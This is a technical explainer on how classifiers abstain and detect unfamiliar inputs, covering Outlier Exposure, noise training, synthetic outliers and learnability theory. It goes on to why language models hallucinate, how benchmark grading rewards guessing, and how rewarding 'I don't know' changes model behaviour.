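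The difference on unfamiliar inputs comes from the optimal constant solution, the output to which these researchers found that networks tend to revert. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average reward for abstaining is 0, so a network that ignored its input would always abstain. The classifier chooses a class only when features of the input raise that class's predicted reward above 0.

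The network can abstain before its predictions fully revert. Suppose the predicted reward for the correct class is 1 on a familiar input and falls linearly towards −3.5 as the input becomes less familiar. It crosses 0 after 22% of that drop, and the network abstains from then on.

An ordinary classifier's constant solution, the single output that minimizes its average training loss across all inputs, is the label frequencies. If abstention is never a target, its frequency is zero, so the classifier can revert completely to these frequencies on an unfamiliar input and still name a class.

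The researchers compared both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. As the test images became less like the training images, the reward-predicting network abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The two earned similar average rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew with the shift. Its average reward was also fairly close to an upper bound, which the researchers obtained by calibrating a classifier's confidence on the shifted test images and then applying the best threshold.

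The ordinary classifier in the experiment had no practical way to abstain, so it was bound to lose points on difficult images. The experiment lacks an important comparison with an ordinary classifier that has an abstention threshold of 0.8, calibrated only on familiar images, which would show how much of the improvement came from predicting rewards. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available, and that they wanted to show the effect of the constant solution.

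The images belonged to known classes, as in the researchers' tests of reversion. Abstaining on them is useful if the network would otherwise get them wrong, but the results don't show what it would do with an image from outside those classes, such as a shoe. The method also relies on reversion, which doesn't always happen.

Even with full reversion, a classifier abstains by default only if the penalties suit the label frequencies. If 95% of the emails used to train a spam filter are legitimate, the average reward for answering "legitimate" is 0.95 − 4 × 0.05, or 0.75, so a filter that reverted fully would call every unfamiliar email legitimate. It would abstain by default only if an error lost more than 19 points. In Chow's terms, the abstention cost c must be less than 1 minus the frequency of the most common class, a limit of 0.05 here and 0.9 for ten equally common digits.

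The other abstention losses can also have a constant solution that abstains. With ten equally common classes, this solution has q = 0.78 for the Deep Abstaining Classifier at a = 0.5, and q = 1 for Deep Gamblers at any payoff between 1 and 10. For Mozannar and Sontag's loss at c = 0.2, q is 0.444 and each class gets only 0.056. Networks trained with these losses might therefore abstain on unfamiliar inputs too, but Kang and colleagues tested only reward prediction.

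Mozannar and Sontag's loss seems the most promising of the three for this purpose. Its target for abstention stays at 0.444 even after the network has memorised every label. The other two losses push q towards zero on each memorised example, which may also lower the abstention output's bias.

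## How much weight must examples of unfamiliar inputs carry?

A designer can add pictures of shoes and other outliers to a digit classifier's training set, with low confidence or abstention as their target, so that the training loss also depends on the classifier's outputs for those pictures. The designer must then choose how much weight to give the outliers relative to the digits. In the ideal case, this weight matters only for inputs that could be either familiar or outliers. Real networks are more sensitive to it, but the choice of outliers seems to matter more than the weight does.

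### The best output for a mixture

Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x and p_out(x) the density of outliers. If outliers have weight w and a uniform target, the total loss is

Σ_x p_in(x) [−Σ_k p(k|x) log q(k|x)] + w Σ_x p_out(x) [−Σ_k (1/K) log q(k|x)]

At a single input, −log q(k|x) appears with a total coefficient of p_in p(k|x) + w p_out/K. These coefficients add up to p_in + w p_out over the K classes. Dividing by that sum turns them into a probability distribution, and cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals its target, so the best output is

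q(k|x) = (p_in p(k|x) + w p_out/K) / (p_in + w p_out) = (p(k|x) + r/K) / (1 + r)

where r = w p_out/p_in. The table gives the best confidence with ten classes.

| r | Confidence, one certain label | Confidence, two equally likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

This is label smoothing with a strength of r/(1 + r), which varies from input to input. When r is 1/9, the strength is 0.1, the usual value.

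Where only outliers occur, r is infinite and the best output is uniform for any positive weight, so a weight of 0.001 works as well as 1,000. Where only familiar inputs occur, r is zero and the best output is the posterior. The weight changes the best output only where the two distributions overlap, and there a larger weight moves it from the posterior toward uniform. Where neither kind of input occurs, the loss still doesn't constrain the output.

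Even in the overlap, the most likely class stays the same, because the formula adds r/K to every class's probability and divides them all by 1 + r. In the ideal case, then, training on outliers lowers confidence without reducing accuracy. If every familiar label is certain, ranking inputs by confidence is also the same as ranking them by p_out/p_in, the density ratio that good detection depends on. Changing w multiplies r by the same factor everywhere, so it changes the level of confidence but not the AUROC. But p_out is the density of the outliers the designer chose, which may differ from the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

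### An abstention class trained on outliers

Suppose the target for outliers is a separate abstention class instead of a uniform output. By the same reasoning, the best output gives class k a probability of p(k|x)/(1 + r) and abstention a probability of r/(1 + r). Abstention is the largest output when r is greater than the true probability of the most likely class. This requires an r above 1 for a clear 7, but only above 0.5 for a scan halfway between a 1 and a 7.

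Where outliers overlap with familiar inputs, a large weight can reduce accuracy because the classifier abstains on some familiar inputs. The right weight depends on how common outliers are in use. If there is one outlier for every ten familiar inputs, w = 0.1 makes the abstention output equal to the true probability that the input is an outlier. If, at the same ratio, naming a class for an outlier is five times as bad as any mistake on a familiar input, w = 0.5 gives the best decisions.

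Outside the overlap, this design separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. The ambiguous scan gets an abstention probability of 0 and the shoe gets 1. With uniform targets, both get low confidence, 0.5 for the scan and 0.1 for the shoe.

The weight also affects what the network outputs if it reverts to its optimal constant solution on an input unlike anything in training. With ten equally common classes, that solution assigns probability w/(1 + w) to abstention and 0.1/(1 + w) to each class. A network that reverted fully would therefore abstain if w were above 0.1, but could still name a class if w were lower.

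### What changes in a real network

The ideal classifier sets its output at each input independently, but a real network uses the same weights for every input. Suppose that on digits and outliers alike, the top logit is 5 above nine equal others, and that the digits are classified correctly. Doubling all the logits lowers the loss on each digit by 0.058 and raises the loss on each outlier by 4.44, so it raises the total loss if w is above 0.013. Even a small weight on outliers can therefore stop cross-entropy training from scaling up the logits, at least until the network learns to distinguish outliers from digits and can enlarge the logits on digits alone.

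A network with limited capacity can map familiar images and outliers to the same features even when the images themselves don't overlap. Suppose that 1% of familiar images and 10% of outliers activate the same features, so the network can't tell them apart. The density ratio for this group is 10, so w = 0.5 gives r = 5 and reduces the best confidence on the group's familiar images with clear labels to 0.25. Lowering w to 0.01 raises that confidence to 0.92, but the outliers in the group get the same confidence.

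Training time also matters, because with w = 0.001 the gradient from the outliers is so small that training may stop long before the network fits them. Because the outlier set is finite, a network can fit every example in it without becoming less confident on other unfamiliar inputs, and a larger weight doesn't correct that.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used the combined loss above to fine-tune classifiers that had already learned their classes, with w = 0.5 for images and w = 1 for text. They chose these weights using artificial outliers, such as scrambled or inverted images, so that accuracy hardly changed. For the CIFAR and house-number networks, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. None of these photographs appeared in the test sets.

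The table shows how well plain confidence detected unfamiliar images. False alarms are the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This is FPR95 with the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images swapped.

| Familiar data | False alarms: before | False alarms: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
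| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the test error only from 5.16% to 5.27%. A network that trained on outliers from the start had a lower error of 4.26%. The ideal formula predicts no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't predict this gain. The extra photographs may have helped the network learn better features.

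The outliers probably included some pictures of cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 classes, because the researchers removed only the images that appear in the CIFAR sets. The formula suggests this does little harm. If 2% of the outliers were indistinguishable from familiar photographs, w = 0.5 would give an r of about 0.01 and a best confidence of 0.99.

Outlier Exposure often worked on images unlike the training outliers. The house-number network's training outliers were photographs of ordinary scenes and objects, but its false alarms on photographed letters fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. The method helped much less when the new classes closely resembled the familiar ones. A CIFAR-100 network's false alarms on CIFAR-10 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and a scene network's false alarms on new kinds of scene stayed at about 87%.

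The researchers found that the type of outlier mattered a great deal. When they used noisy copies of images, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar inputs. More varied outliers improved detection, which they measured on CIFAR-10 by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. It rose from 0.592 without outliers to 0.785 with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 0.851 with 30, but adding more classes barely raised it further. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 outliers worked nearly as well as the full collection.

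Hendrycks and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that classifiers with an abstention class improved when trained on outliers but still performed worse than those trained with uniform targets. Rashid and colleagues trained an extra class with a linear logit on outliers, which improved detection, but they compared it with a baseline trained without outliers. Neither result shows how much the type of target matters when the outliers and their weight are the same.

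### Training on noise and on the worst nearby noise

Hein and colleagues used noise images instead of collecting outliers. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels and half were random pixels, and they smoothed both kinds. Each training batch contained equal numbers of familiar images and noise images, which corresponds to w = 1. They call the method CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation).

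Their loss on noise is the logarithm of the confidence, not the cross-entropy to a uniform target, so it has a different minimum. If an input has a certain label and the classifier gives that label a confidence of c, the combined loss is proportional to

−log c + r log c = (r − 1) log c

This is lowest at c = 1 if r is below 1, and at c = 1/K if r is above 1. The best confidence therefore jumps from 1 to 1/K as r passes 1, whereas a uniform target lowers it gradually. Noise images almost never look like photographs, so r is close to zero on familiar images, and training on noise should do little harm to classification.

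Their second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), is meant to lower confidence on optimised noise as well. During training, it optimises each noise image for 40 steps, instead of the 200 used in testing, and penalises the network's confidence on the result. The table gives mean confidence for their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
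| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimised to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

CEDA lowered confidence on noise to the minimum but left it close to 1 on optimised noise. ACET lowered confidence on both. Neither method lowered confidence on CIFAR-100 or improved the AUROC for it, which was 0.856 with ordinary training, 0.850 with CEDA and 0.852 with ACET. A network can tell noise from photographs without learning which objects are new, so giving noise more weight probably wouldn't help with CIFAR-100.

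ACET worked better on a house-number network, lowering its mean confidence on photographs of classrooms from 0.722 to 0.148, although this network too had trained only on house numbers and noise. Noise may be a better substitute for unfamiliar photographs when the familiar images are much simpler than photographs.

The loss of accuracy was small on all four data sets. Test error increased most on CIFAR-100, where CEDA raised it from 31.97% to 32.74%. On digits, CEDA raised the error from 0.51% to 0.74%, which is a small absolute change but about 45% more errors.

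### Synthetic outliers near the classes

Noise is far from the photographs of new classes that are hardest for a CIFAR-10 network to detect. Some newer methods create outliers by mixing familiar examples from different classes. These outliers are more relevant to new classes, but they are also closer to familiar images, where the formula predicts that they will compete with classification.

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) first compress each training image into a short vector with an autoencoder, a network that can also turn the vectors back into images. They then use optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible, to divide a space into cells, one for each training image. They select neighbouring cells whose vectors point in very different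 directions, mix the two vectors and turn the result into an image. These mixtures make up half of each training batch, and the classifier is trained to give every class equal probability on them.

They compared this with their own runs of CEDA and Outlier Exposure. The table gives the test error of CIFAR-10 networks and their mean confidence on unfamiliar images.

| Outliers in training | Test error | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms |
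|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79% | 0.842 | 0.860 | 0.772 |
| Noise (CEDA) | 8.55% | 0.716 | 0.802 | 0.607 |
| Web photographs (Outlier Exposure) | 6.80% | 0.558 | 0.809 | 0.686 |
| Synthetic mixtures | 7.52% | 0.132 | 0.648 | 0.304 |

The mixtures lowered confidence the most, including on CIFAR-100. Test error rose from 5.79% to 7.52%, although Tang and colleagues write that their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. For a CIFAR-100 network, the error rose from 23.03% to 27.73%, and mean confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 0.563 to 0.619.

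Tang and colleagues' CEDA results also differ from those of Hein and colleagues, who found no change in CIFAR-10 error and a mean confidence of 0.100 on smoothed noise. Tang and colleagues measured an increase in error of almost three percentage points and a mean confidence of 0.605. How much training on outliers raises error evidently depends a lot on the details of training, so a single comparison can't establish which method raises it least.

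On ImageNet, the mixtures lowered mean confidence across five unfamiliar sets from 0.441 to 0.379, but average FPR95 fell only from 65.2% to 63.2%, and test error rose from 23.9% to 26.4%. Confidence on familiar images rose from 0.797 to 0.889, about 15 points above accuracy. The paper reports a calibration error of 0.027 for this network. That can't be right for the same outputs, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

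In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) try to protect accuracy by never giving the classifier a uniform target. They mix the last hidden layer's activations from two images of different classes. A small additional output learns to recognise how far each mixture lies from the centre of the familiar activations, and the loss pulls the mixtures towards that centre. Another loss term penalises mixtures that point in the direction of any class.

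The method relies on *neural collapse*, a pattern that often appears late in training. The activations of each class gather tightly around their average, and these averages lie at equal distances from the centre and at equal angles to one another. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is −1/9. An equal mixture of two then lies at

√(1 − ½ × (1 + 1/9)) = 0.667

of the usual distance from the centre. Mixtures are therefore closer to the centre even before the loss pulls them inward.

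Accuracy went from 95.22% to 95.08% on CIFAR-10, from 77.19% to 78.89% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.37% to 86.60% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The AUROC on new classes resembling the familiar ones was 0.924, 0.831 and 0.842, respectively, but each data set used a different detection score. The length of the activation vector, which is close to what the method trains, worked best on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.431, worse than chance. The researchers say they chose the scores using only familiar validation images, but such images can't show how well a score detects unfamiliar ones.

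Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on the mixtures. Compared with their default of 0.1, on CIFAR-100:

| Largest weight on mixtures | Change in AUROC (points) | Change in FPR95 (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.32 | +0.61 | −0.77 |
| 0.2 | −0.78 | +2.76 | −1.23 |
| 0.5 | −1.26 | +4.25 | −1.41 |

Larger weights made both detection and accuracy worse, so there was no trade-off between them in this range. Halving the weight also reduced both slightly. The useful range was fairly wide, since a fivefold increase in weight changed AUROC by little more than one point. This loss acts on activations instead of class probabilities, so we can't infer the right w for Outlier Exposure from its best weight.

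### When can detection be learned without outliers?

All these methods supply information or guesses about what unfamiliar inputs look like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what is possible without either. The learner is trained only on labelled familiar examples. It is then given a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, in unknown proportions, and has to classify the familiar ones and reject the rest. Detection is *learnable* if some training algorithm approaches the performance of the best classifier in its family as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

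A small example shows why overlap prevents this. Suppose one image is the only possible input, whether familiar or unfamiliar, and every mistake has a loss of 1. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting the image has an average loss of 0.1 and rejecting it has an average loss of 0.9. If 90% are unfamiliar, these losses are reversed. The training set is identical in both cases, so an algorithm that always accepts or always rejects has an average loss 0.8 higher than the best choice in one of them. Tossing a coin is 0.4 worse than the best choice in both. The algorithm can't learn the proportion of unfamiliar inputs from the training set, so the designer of an abstention class has to supply it through w.

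These are the main theorems for average loss:

| Permitted distributions | Further conditions | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| All | At least two classifiers in the family differ in which inputs they reject | No |
| All pairs without overlap | For every input, some classifier rejects it; the family has finite VC dimension; there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept | No |
| All pairs without overlap | Fully connected ReLU networks, or thresholds on their confidence or energy score; mistaking one class for another costs no more than rejecting a familiar input | For some architecture, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
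| A finite number of familiar distributions | Inputs are bounded | If and only if the compatibility condition holds |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs together cover a fixed, finite region with density between 1/b and b | A perfect classifier exists in the family for every pair; the family has finite Natarajan dimension | Yes |

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of classifiers can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The Natarajan dimension extends this idea to several classes. A finite dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it is not enough in the second row, even though familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap there.

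Digital images satisfy the finiteness condition in the third row, but this helps little in practice. With finitely many inputs, a learner can succeed by accepting only images it has already seen, but a guarantee for every distribution would then need a training set comparable in size to the number of possible images. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, that number is about 10^1888.

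The compatibility condition in the fourth row requires a single classifier to be nearly the best possible on both the familiar distribution and every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany it. The condition fails if an unfamiliar distribution overlaps the familiar one and the family contains a perfect classifier for each separately. Fang and colleagues suggest that some tests with closely related new classes may involve such an overlap, and they describe a theory of these cases as an open question.

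The last row is closer to Outlier Exposure. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs together must cover the whole region, any part without familiar inputs must contain unfamiliar ones. The learner can treat that part much like an area filled with outliers. This works only because the coverage assumption rules out unfamiliar inputs concentrated in a tiny part of the region.

It also helps if every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones. If, in addition, the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region and the familiar classes are learnable, a detector based on the nearest training examples becomes as good as possible with enough data. Shoes may meet the distance condition for a digit classifier, but an unfamiliar character that looks almost like a 7 may not.

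If training includes outliers from the same distribution as the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will meet in use, detecting those inputs is ordinary classification with one more class, so the usual guarantees apply. Fang and colleagues exclude this case because they consider it a strong assumption that such outliers are available.

Their negative results also depend on requiring the same rate of improvement for all permitted distributions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish this uniform learnability from a weaker, non-uniform kind, in which, roughly, the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, and they give a learning algorithm for each case where detection is learnable.

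## Do language models trained with cross-entropy behave the same way?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. It predicts the next token from the text so far, and the correct label is the token that came next. As with digits, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and it does not constrain the output for text that never occurs in training. But text differs from labelled images in ways that change where the overconfidence appears.

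### Text as training data

Most pieces of text can continue in many ways, whereas most training images have one clear label. Hundreds of dates can follow the words "She was born on", and no setting of the weights can predict them all from those words. The data are therefore rarely separable, and the high loss on confident errors stops the logits from growing without limit. Flipped labels have the same effect when training on images.

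A long passage usually occurs only once, so a large enough model could memorise what follows it, which would make the data separable again. But pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, goes through most of its text only once or a few times, so the model has little chance to memorise it.

Unlike a digit classifier, a language model can output "I don't know", but cross-entropy rewards that reply only as often as the training text contains it.

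### Calibrated probabilities and invented birthdays

Suppose 5% of the replies to birthday questions in the training text are "I don't know" and the other 95% are dates spread evenly over the year. If the model has no information about a person, the loss is lowest when it assigns 5% to "I don't know" and 0.26% to each date. These probabilities are calibrated, because a date with a probability of 0.26% is right 0.26% of the time. But a chatbot samples one answer from these probabilities, so it gives a date 95% of the time, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

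A language model that always chooses the most probable token can still give a definite date when its probabilities are spread almost evenly over the possible dates. If the dates begin with a month, each of the twelve months gets about 8%, which is more than the 5% for the first word of "I don't know", so the model outputs a month. A digit classifier that is 99% confident that a shoe is a particular digit has a different fault, because the probability itself is too high.

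Researchers call plausible false statements like this date *hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces them because it makes models calibrated. As evidence of calibration, they reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they no longer did after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on rewards.

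They also explain why cross-entropy leads to calibration. For example, the texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability might make up 60% of the training distribution but 70% of what the model generates. Multiplying the model's probabilities for these texts by 0.64, and rescaling everything to add up to one, would bring the 70% down to 60% and lower the loss by 0.023. In general, the derivative of the loss with respect to such a factor equals the gap between the two shares, which they call δ. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end training with a small δ.

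This is a weak form of calibration, since it compares the shares at only one threshold.

### From generating errors to classifying statements

The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues links hallucination to ordinary classification errors. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then define a second task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Half of the examples in this task come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for the task by accepting a text if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid texts, then

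rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification separately:

1. The classifier accepts an error. That error has a weight of 1/(2E) in the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, at least twice as much.
2. The classifier rejects valid texts. If these make up 30% of the training distribution and δ is zero, the model also generates texts below the threshold 30% of the time. At most V/E of this probability can belong to valid texts, because there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E. The rest belongs to errors.

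For a person whose birthday never occurs in training, there are 364 errors and one valid date. If a model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so even the true date is classified as an error. The misclassification rate is one half, and δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 99.726%.

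### Facts that appear once

The Good–Turing estimate can be used to estimate how often people will ask about facts that are missing from the training text. It takes the share of statements about people who appear exactly once as the probability that the next statement will be about somebody new. Suppose a training set has ten birthday statements, six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten statements are about somebody who appears exactly once, so the estimated probability is 20%.

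Kalai and colleagues use this to bound the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. With N training examples, and at least E wrong answers to every question, a pretrained model satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear once and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and 19% for a billion. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises this as hallucination on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model can memorise the facts that appeared once, so it need not make errors on them. The errors come from facts that never appeared, and the share that appeared once helps estimate how many of these there are.

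Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the bound, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in that text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but if only 5% of the training replies were abstentions, its δ would be 0.95 and its loss would be very high.

The share of facts seen once doesn't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may represent such facts poorly, just as they have trouble counting letters because they read tokens instead.

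The theorems also assume that questions come from the same distribution as the training text, so they cover a familiar kind of question about an unknown person, but not an unfamiliar kind of question. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates if this assumption fails. They list unusual prompts as a further cause of errors but don't analyse their effect.

### The dispute over inevitability

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no language model can be free of hallucinations. One proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the correct answer to each input as something other than the answer given by the model at the same position in the list. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. Another proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm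 can do this correctly for every program.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The paper gives the example of a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know".

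Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. In the first proof, an abstention counts as one because it differs from the defined correct answer. In the second, the model can only answer yes or no. Both proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but neither shows that a model must make false statements when it is allowed to abstain. They also don't establish how often a model will fail on the questions people actually ask.

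Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the formula in their proof assigns only one input to each model. Assigning infinitely many inputs to each model would fix the proof.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade the models' answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

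*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When told there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined to answer, so most of those abstentions were sensible.

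The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering with a probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t.

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
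|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay from a probability of two thirds.)

Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that developers should apply this to the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests for hallucination. One model can then be best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas different models are best at different penalties if the penalty isn't stated.

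They acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target when asking a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and no answer also leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess", and treats all errors as equally bad.

The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining hallucination comes from grading. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

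### Four frontier models in February 2026

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a check in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The paper reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the rate of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score. Rounding may put the figures below off by a percentage point or two.

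| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The models' ranking also depends on the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy but second with a penalty of 1.

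When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every nonzero penalty. The score also improved at a penalty of zero, but there a different procedure picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated target rose, but they still answered too often. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at the 0.75 target means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models were therefore overconfident in deciding when to answer, although the test doesn't measure the probabilities they gave to their answers. The researchers used default settings and caution that this isn't a controlled comparison of the models.

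### Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller set of example questions and answers. Some of these examples involve facts the model never learned in pretraining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in those examples. If the examples pair obscure people with dates, the model learns to give a date for any obscure person. Changing the answers in these examples to "I don't know" can lead the model to abstain instead.

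This resembles how image classifiers revert to an optimal constant output. It also resembles training on outliers, except that the developer has to identify which examples are unfamiliar to the particular model.

The same paper applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model can also hallucinate by giving high scores to false statements about unfamiliar subjects. Controlling how it errs made reinforcement learning better at improving the accuracy of long biographies and plot summaries.

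### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives results on four-option medical exam questions. The first row shows results for the models before this training, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

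| Reward r | Answering pays above | Granite: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41% |

At r = −0.5, abstaining is no better than a blind guess among four options, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on everything, the same failure that image classifiers show when the penalty for abstaining is too small. Qwen became more selective about which questions it answered, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 71% to 82%.

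The results in Jha and colleagues' paper only partly support their conclusion that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Qwen's wrong answers fell by 17 percentage points at r = 0.3, but its correct answers fell by the same amount. At r = −0.25, it gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

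On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone never taught Granite to abstain. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of problems. With eight attempts per problem, it would answer "I don't know" at least once on about one problem in 400, too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

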